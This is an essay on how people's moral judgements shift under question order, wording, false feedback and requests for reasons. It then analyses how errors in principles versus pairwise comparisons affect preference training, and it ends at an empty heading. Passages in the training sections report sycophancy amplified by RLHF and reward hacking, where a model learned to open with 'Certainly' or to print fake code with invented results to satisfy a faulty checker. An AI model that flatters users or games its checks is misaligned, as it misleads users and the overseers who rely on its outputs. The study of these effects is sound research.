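Researchers have changed people's moral views by reordering questions, by showing people answers they hadn't given as if they were their own, and by asking people to explain their views. General principles don't seem clearly easier to change than judgements about particular cases. In the largest experiment on question order discussed here, the order changed people's judgements about cases but had no consistent effect on their views of the principle behind those judgements.

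People also change their minds for good reasons, so we learn little from the number of changes until we know what caused them. Suppose the patient who asked for the plain truth now says that the system should comfort her first. A story about a cruel doctor at the start of the form may have swayed her, or she may have been persuaded by the thought that on most nights the truth can't affect any decision before morning. An influence sways someone if she wouldn't accept it as a reason once she knew about it, and persuades her if she would.

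### Changing the order of the cases

Philosophers often test moral principles on the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people accept the diversion but not the push. One justification is the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The man in Push is a means, because his body stops the boxcar, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect.

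Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch as similarly bad. People who saw Switch first were more likely to accept it and still condemn Push. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'.

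At the end, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect by answering "worse", compared with only 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel thinks the order determined whether the two cases looked different, and some philosophers then picked a principle to match.

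The gap grew to 70% against 28% when the researchers arranged a second pair of cases to push answers in the same direction. Those cases were about moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. They have no obvious connection with the doctrine, so either they really influenced people's answers, which is alarming, or some of the effect was chance.

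Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. Instead of Push, half the participants saw a case called Drop, in which you pull a lever to drop someone in front of the boxcar. The order of the cases again affected people's judgements. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time if they saw Switch first and 45% if they saw Push first. Philosophers' views of the doctrine did not shift with the order, as the table shows.

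| Who endorsed the double effect | Order that makes the cases look different | Order that makes them look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, two pairs of cases arranged together, 2012 | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics specialists, two pairs arranged together, 2012 | 62% | 29% |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Non-philosophers, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

The margin of error for philosophers in 2015 runs from 12 points in one direction to 6 in the other. This rules out a 16-point gap like the earlier one, but only under the new conditions, in which other questions came between the trolley cases and the doctrine, and half the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took the version closest to the original, which is too few to say whether the first result was a fluke. The non-philosophers' answers shifted in the opposite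 direction to the one expected, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this.

The researchers varied the order of the cases but always asked about the principles afterwards, so the order could affect people's judgements about the principles only indirectly. It is therefore too early to conclude that judgements about principles resist order effects better than verdicts on cases do. A fairer test would also vary the order of the principles.

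The choice of cases did affect judgements about some principles. One question was whether harming a person face to face is morally better than, worse than or the same as harming someone less directly. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. This difference could be reasonable, because someone who has just imagined pushing a man to his death has a relevant example in mind.

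Another shift is harder to defend. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect 60% of the time after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop, although the victim is a means in both cases and the doctrine therefore applies equally to both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that people found Push more repellent and used the doctrine to explain why. If a developer shows sample answers to the patient before asking for her principles, the choice of samples could influence her in the same way.

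### Changing the words

The 2015 experiment also included a classic test of how wording affects choices. Participants considered a disease that would kill 800 people unless someone acted. They chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and a gamble with a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect seemed just as susceptible.

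Some researchers think the two wordings differ in meaning, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should have responded to each wording the same way whenever it appeared. Instead, people's answers to a second problem shifted towards the choice that the first problem's wording had encouraged.

Not every change of wording has such an effect. In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The framings together shifted both groups' judgements, but when each was analysed separately, only the saved-or-die wording clearly moved the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers it would save or the fisherman it would kill, though Wiegmann acknowledged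 that this result might not survive a correction for testing several effects. All five tests were about particular cases, so they don't show whether judgements about principles are more or less sensitive to wording.

Rewording also affects people who rate prompts for AI systems, as the nuclear reactor requests showed. In a small follow-up survey, Ghafouri and colleagues changed the wording only slightly, and about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores.

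Developers can also shift people's comparisons on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes attempts to make people's choices better match the formula that a learning system assumes they follow. The researchers trained some participants in the formula and reworded the question for others. The rewording moved choices towards the formula, but the effect was statistically significant only for some formulas in some settings. Such training may make the data easier to learn from, but it doesn't show that the formula describes what people wanted beforehand.

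People's judgements can also differ depending on whether a question is abstract or about a specific case. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely determine every decision. They asked one group whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Another group read about a man in that universe who killed his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

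Nichols and Knobe suggested that the murder provoked an emotional reaction that distorted people's judgement, but later work has cast doubt on this. Feltz and Cova combined the available studies in *Moral Responsibility and Free Will* (2014) and found that emotion had little influence on such judgements. Nahmias and Murray argued in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* (2010) that many people who denied responsibility had misread the description as saying that a person's decisions make no difference to what happens.

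If Nahmias and Murray are right, the abstract question partly tested comprehension. Either way, different people answered the two questions, so the difference between their answers doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Handing back the wrong answer

A more drastic method is to tell people that they said the opposite of what they said. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice the reversal. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used this method in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* to compare principles directly with concrete issues.

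Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other rated current issues that illustrated those principles, such as whether governments should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. A slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements that meant the opposite of the original ones. Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of their original view.

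| | General principles | Concrete issues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| Reversals noticed at once | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Reversals that people later said they had noticed | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Total | 44.4% | 50.0% |

The paper's text gives 8% rather than 10.6% for the later reports about principles, which would make the total about 42%.

Participants missed about half the reversals, for both principles and issues, and 69% missed at least one. Hall and colleagues had expected principles to be easier to reverse, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions. Participants did immediately notice fewer reversed principles than reversed issues. The researchers attribute this gap to politically active participants, who were better at spotting reversed issues. After accounting for this, they found no difference between principles and issues.

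That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The raw gap of 15 percentage points comes from about 270 reversals, and it would be statistically significant in a simple test that treated each reversal as independent. The people who said only afterwards that they had noticed something are also hard to classify, because by then the experimenter was asking increasingly pointed questions. At most, the experiment gives weak evidence that principles are easier to reverse.

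When explaining their answers, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. This figure comes from independent raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Participants who thought their moral opinions were strong were no more likely to notice a reversal. Even when people had chosen the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of reversals.

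Hall and colleagues resist calling all of these non-attitudes, since that would mean about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral questions of the day. People may instead trust a written record more than their memory, and then look for reasons that fit it. Or they may reconsider as they read, and give sincere reasons for a new opinion.

*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes an attempt to help people notice false answers. The researchers expected participants to reject a false answer more often if they reread the case before seeing the answer, since their original reaction would have time to return, but rereading the case first made no difference.

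### Do the new opinions last?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for a week after a similar trick. In the first experiment, 140 people rated their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. A tablet then moved two of their answers across the midpoint. Participants corrected 48% of these changes and accepted the rest. They answered the same questions again a few minutes later and after about a week.

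Of the altered answers that people had accepted, 73% were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answers minutes later, and 41% were a week later. Only about 12% of the unaltered answers crossed the midpoint over the week. But the accepted answers were not typical, because people were more likely to correct the opinions they held confidently. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the person noticed the change, and about 26% of these had crossed the midpoint after a week, compared with about 12% of the unaltered answers. The average shift caused by the alterations fell from about 13 points to about 5.

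Half the participants also had to explain their answers. When participants accepted a false answer, their opinions minutes later had moved about 10 points more if they had argued for it than if they had only acknowledged it. The experimenter offered no arguments, so participants had persuaded themselves. This comparison has the same weakness, because participants who gave explanations also corrected more of the altered answers. The extra shift was also not significant across all the altered answers. However, Strandberg and colleagues replicated their main findings, including the effect of arguing, with 232 people.

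In that second experiment, people who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the errors, while those more involved in politics did not. A habit of checking may therefore protect people more than interest in the subject does.

### Swapping an annotator's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people comparing AI answers notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty online participants each chose the better answer in 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did.

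One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The design of Wu's study may partly explain why comparisons between answers looked much easier to reverse than the moral statements in Hall's study. Wu's participants had to remember unfamiliar texts about subjects they may not have cared about, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained their choice. The measure was also strict, because the language models that coded the explanations counted a detection only if the participant explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had picked. By the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness, and nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire though they had never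 objected to it.

The finding casts doubt on the practice of showing people a record of their choice and treating a fluent explanation as confirmation. If the patient's settings wrongly listed comfort as her preference, she might confirm them and supply a reason, and any guidance a developer wrote from that reason would be based on the error. The finding doesn't mean that 91% of annotators' choices are wrong, because the participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation has no swaps.

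### Asking people for their reasons

Asking for reasons seems like a way to separate considered values from accidental ones. It can also change the values.

In *Values as Truisms* (1998), the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson argue that most people have few reasons ready for widely shared values such as equality and helpfulness, because they have never needed to defend them. When Maio and Olson asked participants to analyse their reasons for such values, those participants changed their ratings of the values more than participants who hadn't done the analysis. The ratings changed less when the researchers had first helped participants build up supporting reasons.

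If Maio and Olson are right, someone can repeat a principle for years without ever thinking about it. The patient who says "tell me the truth" might give the same answer on every retest but change it the first time somebody asks her why. Her original answer could still be true. She may care a great deal about honesty but be bad at explaining why, so the reasons she comes up with describe her concern poorly.

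In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else. Many people relented when the researchers confronted them with counterexamples.

This looks more like persuasion, because a counterexample is directly relevant to a rule containing the word "never". Suppose the patient says that the system must never hold anything back. The developer asks whether it should wait an hour before explaining a frightening result if her doctor will be there by then. If she says yes, she has learned something about her rule, and the developer now knows that she meant "almost never". Still, a clever interviewer could produce counterexamples to almost any rule but not raise any against the rules they like.

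Reasoning can also lead people to worse choices. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler think that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, which may have little to do with what they like.

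Experts can rank jams, so the experiment could check people's judgements against the experts' rankings. Nobody can rank the patient's possible attitudes to bad news in that way, so a similar experiment can't show whether giving reasons would make her judgement better or worse. The jam experiment does show that a considered answer isn't automatically closer to what a person cares about than a quick one.

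### When is a change of mind an improvement?

In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle* (1999), Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments about reasoning and decision problems, some for the answer that experts accept and some against it. People moved towards the accepted answer more than away from it. Stanovich and West argue that if people who understand an issue better tend to accept a norm, that counts in favour of the norm.

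The advantage of this approach is that people read arguments for both sides, so those who merely go along with whatever they read last should move in both directions. It is less clear that the results carry over to values. People often stand by lottery choices that break an accepted rule, even after reading the arguments against them, and a conflict between honesty and comfort has no accepted answer to move towards. A developer could find out which arguments change more patients' minds, but those arguments might just be better written.

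Telling people to think harder doesn't reliably protect their judgements from irrelevant influences, such as the order in which they see cases. In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49), but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Reflection did change their answers, as they gave the two trolley cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the other participants.

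A minute and a half is not much time to reflect, but many of the philosophers had thought about these cases for years, and those who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by the order of the cases.

Readers of Schwitzgebel's post raised two central objections. One was that fitting principles to one's verdicts about cases is a good way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way might be true, but that the order of the cases had influenced the verdicts, and philosophers wouldn't accept order as a reason. His complaint is about that influence, so it doesn't apply to someone who revises a rule because of a case she has judged well.

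The other reader suggested telling people about the order effect and letting them reconsider. This would apply the test for being swayed quite directly, since people would learn what had influenced them and could reject it. Schwitzgebel thought the suggestion might work, but that it might also strengthen the effect by making people more eager to look consistent. Even if their answers became stable, they could still be wrong.

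In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, perhaps one with more knowledge and more time to think. However, there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. You could ask your idealised self which way is best, but you would first have to decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as you choose to give them, so you still have to decide some of your values yourself.

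Suppose the patient spends an evening with a friend who nursed a dying parent, and comes to think that comfort matters more than she had realised. If she had spent the evening with her lawyer instead, she would have decided that she needs every fact at once. She would learn only true things in either conversation and afterwards endorse everything that had persuaded her, yet she would end up with different rules. Asking whether she would accept the influence as a reason doesn't settle which rule to use, because her answer depends on which conversation she has had.

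This weakens any claim that a survey or interview has found what people would want "on reflection". Anyone making that claim needs to specify the kind of reflection, including who chose the examples and whether anyone argued the other side. Many philosophers regard choosing principles without knowing one's own position in society as a fair procedure, but it is still one procedure among several.

A developer could learn more by using several procedures with the same people. Suppose the patient considers the question after talking to her friend, after talking to her lawyer and after a week on her own. If she concludes each time that she wants the truth about anything that affects a decision, her conclusion doesn't depend much on the procedure. If her conclusions differ, the developer could tell her so and ask which she trusts, though she might change that judgement too.

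Checking whether a new view lasts is useful but not sufficient. Strandberg's participants adopted opinions after a tablet showed them altered versions of their own answers, and some of those opinions were still there a week later. It would also help to tell the person what might have influenced her, such as the cruel doctor at the top of the form, and then ask again.

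## Does a mistaken principle do more harm in training than a mistaken comparison?

A mistaken principle can do more harm because it produces the same error in every case it covers. Random mistakes in comparisons largely cancel out as a developer collects more comparisons, but more labels based on a wrong principle repeat the same mistake. However, comparisons can also share a bias, and a principle is easier to inspect and correct than thousands of separate choices.

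### Random errors in comparisons

Suppose that a patient, judging carefully, would prefer the blunt answer to the reassuring one in a share p of comparisons. Suppose also that a random share e of her choices come out the wrong way round. The data will show a choice for bluntness whenever a real choice for it survives, or whenever an error reverses a choice against it:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

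Suppose e is 15%, within the 6–20% range that Keswani and colleagues found for departures from people's usual answers about kidney patients. If her true rate is 80%, the observed rate is 71%, and if her true rate is 55%, the observed rate is 53.5%. As long as e is below 50%, she still chooses the answer she really prefers more than half the time, so the ranking stays the same.

The errors do shrink the lead. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points between the two answers, and a 71% preference to a gap of only 0.90. A smaller lead also takes more labels to detect. With n labels, a rate close to 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so the developer needs about 400 labels to put a 5-point lead two standard errors above an even split. If errors reduce the lead to 3.5 points, she needs about 816. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed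 grows by a factor of roughly

1 / (1 − 2e)²

This is about 2 when e is 15%, and 25 when e is 40%.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a related result for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, their upper limit on the trained model's shortfall is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate, and falls with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the limit constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors. They also adjust the training formula so that random errors cancel on average and no longer shrink the gap. The adjustment requires the error rate, which developers rarely know, so the researchers propose tuning it on held-out data.

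### Errors that come together

A developer might use the principle "prefer the more honest answer" to label 10,000 pairs of answers. If comfort should have mattered more than honesty when a patient was frightened, the labels for those cases will all be wrong in the same direction.

Statisticians measure the cost of such shared errors with the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise average. If N labels have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

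effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N labels are worth N independent ones if the correlation, ρ, is 0, and only one if it is 1. With a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 labels are worth 10,000 / 500.95, or about 20 independent ones. A million labels would also be worth about 20, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. The first hundred labels already provide about 17.

A correlation of 0.05 between errors can easily arise. A developer might be equally likely to choose either of two wordings for her instructions, one that leads annotators to get 7% of labels wrong and another that leads them to get 23% wrong. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, they have a correlation of about 0.05 when we don't know which wording she chose.

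The 10,000 labels are worth only 20 for questions that the shared error affects, such as how often honesty should take priority over comfort. A reward model could still learn a lot from them about which answers are honest, because someone can recognise honesty and still be wrong about when it should take priority.

### One principle against many comparisons

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a principle has a 5% chance of being wrong throughout, while each comparison has an independent 15% chance of being wrong. Here is what a developer could expect from 10,000 labels:

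| | Labels from the principle | Labels from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 500 | 1,500 |
| Usual result | None wrong (95% of the time) | 1,430–1,570 wrong (about 95% of the time) |
| Bad result | All 10,000 wrong (5% of the time) | Slightly more than 1,570 wrong |

The principle makes a third as many errors on average but has a far worse bad case. Which source is safer depends on how many comparisons the developer can collect on the same question. If she goes with the majority, her risk falls quickly:

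| Comparisons on the same question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that the principle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 5% |

She would do better to trust the principle when there are three comparisons or fewer, and the comparisons when there are five or more. A principle is therefore most useful for situations that rarely come up in the comparison data.

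A mistaken principle is usually right in most cases but lacks an exception. If "tell me the truth even if it upsets me" is right 95% of the time and wrong on the patient's most frightened nights, the developer again gets about 500 wrong labels out of 10,000. This time she is certain to get them, and they all concern the nights when the answer matters most to the patient. A reward model would learn the wrong ranking for those nights as confidently as the right one for the others.

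### Bias in comparisons

The comparisons did better there because their errors were independent, which real errors often aren't. Suppose people would choose the blunt answer 60% of the time if they weighed both answers properly, but in 20% of comparisons they pick the warmer one without weighing either. The blunt answer then wins only 0.8 × 60%, or 48% of the time, and the ranking reverses. This changes only 12% of the labels, because in the other 8% of comparisons people would have picked the warmer answer anyway. Reversing 20% of the labels at random would have left the blunt answer ahead, at 56%.

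More comparisons would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this problem for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In its mathematical analysis, the bias remains even when the reward model has unlimited data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises when such a bias affects training. Roughly, if answers that endorse the user's beliefs score higher on average than answers that don't, training will make the system endorse those beliefs more often.

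*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats this as evidence in favour of training on explicit rules or on oversight by other models. But someone who likes flattery may also write rules that favour it, so the conclusion follows only if the people who write the rules, and the models that apply them, are less biased than the annotators.

There is some evidence that annotators' disagreements are not just random slips. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They attributed 37% of the disagreements between annotators to different thresholds (such as how bad a flaw has to be before it counts), 29% to different criteria and 28% to the subjectivity of the question. An annotator with an unusually high threshold for harm will probably apply it in every comparison, so a developer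 needs more annotators, rather than more labels from each, to average out such differences. Even that won't help if most annotators lean the same way, as the less consistent raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues did by giving lower harm ratings.

### What training does with the errors

A reward model's mistakes can matter more as training goes on, because the system learns to produce whatever scores well. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums of decimal numbers, where they could always work out the right answer. A program rewarded each answer it judged correct, and the researchers deliberately introduced different errors into it.

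Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers written in English also mostly slowed it, since one model learned to answer in Chinese instead. Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. In one test, the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving at 64% correct, compared with 86% under an accurate program. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like computer code, followed by an invented result, and ended up with less than 1% correct.

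The results differed because answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained sound arithmetic, whereas those that imitated code usually didn't. A principle could have either effect. If a developer rewards answers for mentioning a prognosis, the system might learn to give careful prognoses, or to state one confidently for every patient.

A program that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, whether too high or too low, did less harm than one that accepted only those on one side, even though the one-sided program accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The one-sided program seems to have pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimating.

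Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, likewise conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. They describe a measure that connects these experiments to the arithmetic of random flips:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If both shares equal e, then J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrank the patient's preference. In theory, when errors are random, the system still learns if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Random errors at 15% give a J of 0.7, while a principle that reverses every verdict gives a J of −1.

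The survey's studies of rubrics fit this pattern. Training on rubrics with reversed criteria cut one system's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics caused a gradual decline. A better judge doesn't necessarily make up for a bad rubric. In another study, a strong judge applied a rubric without the growing errors that a weak judge made, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained system's answers on 78% of prompts.

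Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong. Of the 46 studies that trained a system, 44 used models from a single family, Qwen. Random errors aren't always harmless. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, close to the 76% it reached without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

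### From words to verdicts

A comparison of two answers can be used as a label directly, but a principle has to be interpreted first, and the interpretation may be wrong. If the principle has a 5% chance of being wrong and the model applying it has a separate 10% chance of misreading it throughout, the chance that the principle is right and the model reads it correctly is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The remaining 14.5% is almost the same as the error rate of a single comparison, but an error in the principle or in the model's reading of it affects all the labels at once.

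Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give an example close to the patient's in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. A user feels tired and can't concentrate. Three sensible principles for the answer are to be accurate, to refer the user to experts and to reduce anxiety. The answer an annotator judges best might warn of a possible brain tumour or promise that nothing is wrong, depending on which principle the annotator puts first. A developer who lists the principles without ranking them leaves the ranking to whoever applies them.

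To see how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply 21 principles separately to pairs of answers from two public datasets. On 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. When all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, the human annotators still chose the other answer 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% in the second.

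Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be unfair to the annotators. The researchers picked the principles themselves, and the principles could count as agreeing when only one favoured an answer and the other 20 were neutral. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles. Its own choices went against them less than 1% of the time, as we would expect when the same model interprets the principles and makes the choices. Two other models went against them 7–16% of the time.

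In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested a document in real use, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Three leading models of the time read the whole document and judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Any two of them agreed on 68–77% of responses, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.42. One model flagged 48% of responses as problematic, while the others each flagged about 36%.

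In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the system wrote one. One judge found no violation, because nothing in the curriculum was false. Another thought leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be accurate. The patient's rule, "Tell me the truth", also doesn't settle whether the system may leave out a survival statistic she hasn't asked for.

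These agreement rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force a choice between two values. But a developer most needs a principle to be clear in conflicts of that kind.

Having several models interpret the principle and vote helps less than it would if they didn't tend to make the same errors. The formula for effective sample size also applies to several judges judging one case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, it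 would have been right about 94% of the time.

Adding more judges barely helps, since Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were still worth only about two votes on similar tasks. Using judges from different model families helps somewhat more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A second model from another company is therefore likely to add more than a second prompt for the same model. None of these tasks involved values, so the correlations could be higher or lower when models interpret a principle such as honesty.

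### Finding and fixing the error

The best argument for principles is that a developer can correct a mistake in one place. There are usually few principles, and anyone can read them if the developer publishes them. Suppose she discovers that a model applying "prefer the more honest answer" counts tactful omissions as lies. She can rewrite the sentence and have a model relabel all 10,000 pairs of answers. If her annotators had penalised tactful omissions in their comparisons, she would have to work out which choices were affected and pay people to make them again. In both cases, she would have to repeat the training that used the faulty labels.

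She can use disagreement to decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models broke the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where their responses differed widely, compared with 0.7% where they responded alike. Some of these failures exposed contradictions in the document. For example, a model is supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and it may be unable to do both when a possible researcher asks for such information. The judges' disagreement over the science curriculum likewise points to a sentence that OpenAI could clarify.

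Research on automatic checks also suggests that fixing errors at their source can be efficient. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers found programming tasks whose tests accepted faulty code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

But someone has to notice that a principle is wrong, and reading it may not be enough. The patient could agree with "tell me the truth even if it upsets me" every time they reread it. A few independent comparisons would be a better check. If each has a 15% chance of error, about 15% of them should disagree with a sound principle, and about 85% with one that is wrong in every case. Eleven comparisons would almost always be enough to tell the two apart.

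A missing exception is much harder to spot. If the principle is wrong only on the 5% of nights when she is most frightened, the overall rate of disagreement rises from 15% to just 18.5%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. The rate on those nights would be 85%, but she would see this only if she had recorded which nights they were.

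## What happened when systems were built on judgements about values?

In an experiment with 6,488 people, a system that recommended what people wished they wanted left them feeling better off than one that recommended what they actually wanted. At a food charity, most participants felt that a model trained on their comparisons represented them better than the rules they had written. AI companies have consulted the public about principles for language models, but their staff still decide what the principles say. Very little of this work shows whether people still held the same values weeks or months later.

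### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders for news articles. To collect training data, they showed 898 people social media posts of 52 articles. For each article, people answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on 100-point scales. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to take people's "read now" and "save for later" answers about 42 of the articles and predict their actual and ideal preferences for the other ten.

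The models predicted ideal preferences about as well as actual ones, with average errors of 24 and 25 points respectively. In both cases, people rated the article a model picked for them higher than the most popular article overall, by 6.6 points for actual preferences and 3.2 for ideal ones. The advantage may be smaller for ideal preferences because people's ideals are more alike than their tastes. These figures don't measure whether people would give the same answers if asked again, but the models couldn't have beaten the popular choice if people had answered the "ideally" question at random.

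In the main experiment, new participants gave "read now" and "save for later" answers for the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the other ten. Depending on the group, it was the article they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both recommenders beat random picks on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 people for whom the recommenders would have picked different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

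| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
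| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

The ratings are on seven-point scales, and the last column assumes the two groups were the same size. People who received the ideal recommendation were almost a quarter less likely to choose the article, which is a large loss for a company that earns money from clicks. The recommendation had a moderate positive effect on whether people felt better off, and small effects on what they would pay and whether they would return. Nobody had to pay, so the $2.19 is only a stated intention.

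The experiment lasted a single session, so people judged whether they were better off minutes after reading. The ideal recommender was more likely to pick an article with personal finance tips, for example, and the other recommender one about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks they ought to read about finance may also think they ought to feel better off afterwards. If so, the "better off" rating partly measures the same ideal again. The researchers could have asked people a month later whether the tips had been useful.

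The conflict between what people wanted and what they wished they wanted was also fairly mild. In the training data, among people whose two recommendations differed, the ideal pick scored 14.8 points higher than the actual pick on the "ideally" question and only 4.4 points lower on the "actually" question. The conflict might be much sharper for a patient who wants the truth in principle but craves reassurance at night.

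### Rules against comparisons at a food charity

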